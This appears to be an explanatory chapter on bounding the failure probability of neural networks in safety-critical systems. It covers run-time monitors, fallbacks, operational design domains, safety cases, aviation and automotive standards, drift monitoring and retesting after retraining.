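Suppose tests show that a network fails on at most a share $p$ of familiar inputs, and a fraction $e$ of production inputs is unfamiliar. The mixture bound assumes that the network may fail on every unfamiliar input. Now add a run-time monitor that flags a share $r$ of the unfamiliar inputs and sends them to a safe fallback, such as a person or a slower simulation. Only the unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses can still cause failures, so

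$$\text{pfd}\;\le\;(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-r)$$

The table shows the bound when $e$ is 1% and $p$ is 0.0001.

| Monitor's recall on unfamiliar inputs | Bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0% (no monitor) | 0.0101 |
| 50% | 0.0051 |
| 93% | 0.0008 |
| 99% | 0.0002 |

An engineer can also use the budget to decide what to work on next. At 93% recall, the missed inputs account for 0.0007 of the 0.0008 bound. If she lowers $p$ tenfold with far more testing on familiar inputs, the bound falls only to about 0.0007. If she instead restricts the network's use so that half as many inputs are unfamiliar, it falls to about 0.00045.

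The weak point is $r$, because a monitor's recall is unknown on conditions that nobody has sampled. SmOOD's 93% recall for climb time applies only to designs from the space it was trained on. Recall is fairly easy to establish with a random sample of the unfamiliar inputs that production will bring. If a monitor flags all 42 inputs in such a sample, its developers can state with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 93%. A team that can't collect such a sample has no statistical grounds for assuming any recall above zero, and with zero recall the bound returns to 0.0101.

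The formula also holds only if the fallback never fails. Suppose the monitor has 93% recall but also flags 5% of familiar inputs by mistake, and the fallback fails on 1% of the inputs it receives. Out of 10,000 inputs, the fallback receives 93 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, and fails on about 6 of them. This raises the bound from 0.0008 to about 0.0014, mostly because of the false alarms.

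False alarms do more harm when the fallback has limited capacity. Suppose the fallback is a person who can check only 300 of those 588 inputs and can't tell in advance which alarms are real. The network's answer stands for the rest. On average she checks about 47 of the 93 unfamiliar inputs, so the effective recall drops from 93% to 47%. The bound rises to about 0.0054 even if she never makes a mistake.

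A team can lower the bound by allowing for the unfamiliar inputs the network gets right, but only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the network's errors. Suppose the network fails on 20% of unfamiliar inputs and the monitor misses 7%. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on 1.4% of unfamiliar inputs, which adds only 0.00014 to the budget. But if they have a common cause, the network could be wrong on every input the monitor misses, and the right figure is 0.0007, five times as much. The climb-time network had this problem, because the straight line that made it wrong about heavy aircraft would also have looked normal to SmOOD.

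### Where the residual risk comes from

The table lists the main causes of residual risk, with an example of each for a network that reads road signs.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions nobody specified | Nobody listed wildfire smoke | $e$ is larger than the team thinks |
| Specified conditions tested too thinly | One picture covers all snow at night | $p$ does not hold for every input the team treats as familiar |
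| Wrong rules or test oracles | A test accepts "40" for a sign that reads 60 | The true $p$ is higher than the measured one |
| Monitor misses | The monitor accepts a smoky picture | $r$ is below 100% |
| False alarms that overload the fallback | A driver gets so many requests to take over that he ignores them | The effective $r$ falls |
| Failures shared by network and monitor | Dirt on the lens turns an 8 into a 3, and the picture still looks normal | $r$ is lowest on the network's errors |
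| Change after release | A country redesigns its signs | $e$, $p$ and $r$ are all out of date |

Adding more tests of the same kind mainly helps when there were too few. The new tests use the same list of conditions and the same oracle, so they repeat any mistakes in either.

Engineers can estimate how common unspecified conditions are from a random record of use. Suppose a survey car records 20,000 randomly chosen scenes, engineers sort them into types, and 40 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene belongs to a type they haven't seen is then 40/20,000, or 0.2%. This gives the team a starting value for $e$, but only for the roads and seasons in the survey, and only if the people who sort the scenes notice what is unusual about them.

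### Restricting the conditions of use

Engineers can reduce $e$ directly by narrowing the operational design domain. For aircraft, Torens and Gupta (2025) list possible limits on altitude, lighting, weather and location, such as operating only between 10 am and 2 pm.

A restriction works well when accuracy depends on something that is easy to measure. A brightness limit, for example, would have avoided many of the CIFAR-10 network's errors on brightened photographs. A useful limit is harder to write when nobody knows what makes the network fail, and an obvious one may not help, as with air pressure in the cyclone experiment.

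EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets separate domains for a whole system and for the AI component inside it in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). For example, an aircraft might be allowed to land at night even if its vision network works only by day, as long as the system detects the darkness and another function takes over. EASA considers such limits relatively simple to monitor when a network receives a few measurements, but much harder when it receives images or language.

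The developers must also show that they have tested the whole domain. In its guidance, EASA asks for test data that cover the domain with "the necessary level of completeness". Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that there is no standard way to demonstrate this. They propose a method and try it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

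They divide the difference in altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. The number of combinations is

$$100\times 32\times 32\times 60=6{,}144{,}000$$

and the system's previous advice multiplies it further. Their database held 1.97 million recorded states, which could cover at most a third of these combinations.

They then use physics to remove combinations that cannot matter. For example, two aircraft 1,500 feet apart in altitude and 5 seconds from their closest point are safe. Even if both move towards each other at the domain's top vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, they will still be more than 950 feet apart. Steps like this shrank the space by roughly 60%, and the method lists every remaining combination that lacks a test, so engineers know what to run next.

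A combination counts as covered after a single recorded state. Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. The method also depends on the five variables being the right ones. None of them represents a faulty altitude sensor, so even full coverage would not show how the system behaves when that sensor is faulty.

### Standards and law

Carmakers follow ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Engineers use it to sort driving scenarios into four areas, which the table illustrates with the sign reader.

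| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | It reads clear signs by day, as tests confirmed | It misreads snowy signs, and the engineers know this |
| **Unknown** | It would read signs correctly in drizzle, but nobody has checked | It would misread signs in smoke, and nobody has thought of smoke |

Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the network or restricting its use. They have to discover what is in the unknown hazardous area before they can shrink it. Domain-aware testing is good at this, because a test that exposes a new fault turns an unknown hazard into a known one. Nobody can list the unknown hazards that remain, so engineers have to argue that these hazards are rare enough.

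ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI in cars. ISO concluded that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for it to set detailed requirements that would reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. The document focuses instead on how each project can argue that its own system is safe. It covers machine learning in general, and ISO states that it does not cover deep neural networks in detail.

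ISO already plans to revise the document. In June 2026, ISO started work on a technical report about applying it to practical cases. On 7 October 2026, ISO added a project for the first part of a successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, to its work programme.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that it is needed because ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, are insufficient for highly automated vehicles. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires a safety case, and UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for a good one. When the first edition came out, its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, explained that it sets no pass mark or acceptable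 level of risk. Two companies could therefore conform to it while accepting very different risks.

According to UL Standards & Engagement, a US bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of self-driving trucks to present a safety case that each truck is at least as safe as one without the automated system. The organization also reports that the delivery company Gatik already bases its safety case on the UL 4600 standard, which shows that the standard is usable but not that it prevents accidents.

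EASA's 2024 guidance excludes machine learning from on-board systems at the two highest levels of criticality, at least until the agency has more experience. It also rules out networks that keep learning in operation. It requires developers to test with OOD inputs and to plan for production inputs that fall outside the domain.

EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between a network's error in development and its error in operation. One classical bound on this gap $G$ is

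$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong, and $d$ measures how flexible the family of networks is. If $d$ and $n$ are both a million, the bound is 0.83, which is useless for an error rate. Getting it down to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead. Either way, the result applies only if operation brings the same distribution of inputs.

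EASA's guidance makes an exception for networks that stand in for a detailed simulation, including aircraft design networks like Bombardier's, and allows all their test data to come from that simulation. This is practical, but the test then measures only how well the network agrees with the simulation, and any error in the simulation carries over to the oracle.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its guidance to update the 2024 version. The draft extends the framework to operations where the human user is remote or absent, and was open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

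Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do so, but gives no failure rate. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in phases. In aviation, these duties have to fit with the existing safety rules (EASA, 2026). EASA published detailed specifications for this purpose in November 2025 and still describes them as a proposal. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026), the agency planned a second proposal that year to apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

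### Does a safety case justify confidence?

UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. For the sign reader, the main claim might be that the car acts on a misread sign at most 8 times in 10,000. The claims in the budget support it: the network misreads at most 1 in 10,000 familiar signs, at most 1% of signs are unfamiliar, the monitor catches at least 93% of those, and the fallback is safe. Each needs its own evidence, such as random tests for $p$ and a road survey for $e$.

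Engineers disagree about how much confidence such an argument deserves. Sämann and Gross, citing earlier work by Burton and colleagues, treat it as a way to prove that a network meets its safety requirements. A sceptic can reply that the developers choose the evidence, and that even a well-organised argument doesn't help with a condition everyone involved overlooked, such as smoke.

The disagreement is largely about what to assume if the argument turns out to be flawed. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree $c$ that the argument is sound, and the argument supports a failure probability of at most $p^*$. If it is unsound, she has no bound at all, so the most she can claim is

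$$\text{pfd}\;\le\;c\,p^*+(1-c)$$

With $c$ = 99% and $p^*$ = 0.0008, the bound is about 0.0108. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the argument. To claim a bound of 0.001, she would need to be 99.98% sure that nobody had overlooked anything important. Her confidence also shrinks as the argument gets longer. If it rests on ten claims and she is 99% sure of each, she may be only 90% sure that they are all true.

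A flaw in the argument doesn't make the system fail every time. If the car would misread at most 1 sign in 100 even when the argument is unsound, the bound drops to about 0.0009. But the figure of 1 in 100 is another claim about conditions that nobody foresaw, and it needs evidence too.

The sceptics therefore seem right that a safety case rarely supports a very low failure rate by itself. It is still valuable because it sets out each assumption, so reviewers can challenge it before release and operators can check it afterwards. Bensalem and colleagues note a similar division between a "binary" and a "probabilistic" view of safety. A regulator needs elements of both, since the evidence is probabilistic but the decision to approve a system is yes or no.

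### Fallbacks that fail for different reasons

A fallback reduces risk most when it fails on different inputs than the network does. Sämann and Gross suggest switching to a second network with different training data or different sensors, or to an emergency mode that ends the operation as soon as possible. A sign reader could also fall back on a stored map of speed limits. Snow doesn't affect the map, but roadworks can make it wrong.

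Evidence from the systems described earlier supports choosing a fallback that works differently from the network it backs up. SmOOD's physics simulation nearly halved the error in predicted climb times, and DeepMind's hurricane model improved track forecasts when combined with physics-based models. By contrast, the three networks that voted on handwritten digits missed most of another network's failures, probably because they made the same mistakes. EASA accordingly tells developers who rely on duplicate components to check that their errors are uncorrelated.

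Ideally, engineers would use unfamiliar inputs to check whether two networks' errors are unrelated. Two networks can have unrelated errors on clear days and still both fail in smoke if neither had any smoke in its training data.

Switching to a fallback also takes time. The monitor that Sämann and Gross tested needed 50 images, or ten seconds, to separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions completely. If a car enters an unfamiliar condition once an hour, it processes up to 50 of that hour's 18,000 images before the alarm. In the worst case, this delay adds 0.0028 to the budget, more than three times the 0.0008 calculated above. A car could react sooner by using single images, but its monitor would miss more unfamiliar conditions and raise more false alarms.

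People are useful fallbacks, as the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial probably were, but they need time and information to take over. EASA warned in 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

### Staged release

In a staged release, developers begin with a few vehicles, hospitals or users and expand only if the results are good. This limits the harm from an early failure and gives developers inputs from real use. If a condition affects 1 input in 10,000, then 30,000 independent inputs have a 95% chance of including it at least once, even if no one anticipated it.

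However, the pilot has to resemble the later use. A pilot that runs a car only from May to September won't show how it handles snow. Similarly, good results at one hospital don't guarantee good results at the next. The commercial sepsis program's uneven results are a good reason to introduce such software one site at a time and measure its accuracy at each.

Someone must also find out which answers were wrong, and that can take much longer than the first few weeks of a release, as it did in the mammography trial.

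### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can change after release, so operators need to check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. EASA asks developers to decide in advance which data to record, what values to expect, which thresholds should trigger action and how often to check.

For example, suppose a network has a 1% failure rate at release. Each week, people label 300 randomly chosen production inputs, and the operator investigates if the network gets 8 or more wrong. If the failure rate is still 1%, chance alone triggers an investigation in about one week out of 85. If the rate rises to 3%, the check has about a 68% chance of catching the increase in the first week and a 90% chance within two.

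This check works for any kind of shift, including a change in the correct answers, because people supply new labels. But it requires many more labels when the network is reliable. To detect a rise in the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 equally fast, people would have to label 30,000 inputs a week.

Operators can monitor unlabelled inputs with much less work, for instance by tracking how often it snows or how confident the network is. These measures can reveal a change in the inputs, but they would miss the new user who considers newsletters spam. A sensible compromise is to monitor the inputs continuously and regularly label a small random sample, labelling more when the inputs change.

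Alarms can call for different responses. Bensalem and colleagues suggest ignoring a misclassification that doesn't affect what the system does, switching to a simpler controller if a misclassification could cause harm, and sending new situations to the developers to help them improve the network.

So far, the case for drift monitoring rests more on reasoning than on field results. EASA expects good techniques to emerge from experience in service, which implies that aviation does not have them yet.

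### Retraining and retesting

When monitoring reveals a weakness, developers can collect labelled examples of it and retrain the network. A targeted correction can help a great deal, as it did for the European Centre's forecasts of storm strength.

Retraining can also break behavior that was already correct, as happened when Ben Braiek and colleagues retrained the angle-of-attack network on violations found by the swarm search. Even a new random seed can change how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Developers therefore have to retest the network across the whole domain, and the monitor too if it relies on the network's internal features. The contents of ISO/PAS 8800 reflect this order, with retraining followed by new validation, approval and deployment.

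The new tests should use new data. EASA warns that if developers change a network because of its test results, they may no longer be able to treat that test set as independent. Suppose a team requires a network to pass on 300 inputs without a failure. A network that fails on 1% of inputs has only a 5% chance of doing so. If the first version fails, the team retrains it and tests it again on the same inputs. After 20 versions that each fail on a different 1% of inputs, there is a 63% chance that at least one has passed. If the team releases that version because it passed, it will claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, even though the network is no better than the versions that failed. To avoid this, the team can use the first 300 inputs to choose a version, then test that version once on 300 inputs that played no part in the choice.
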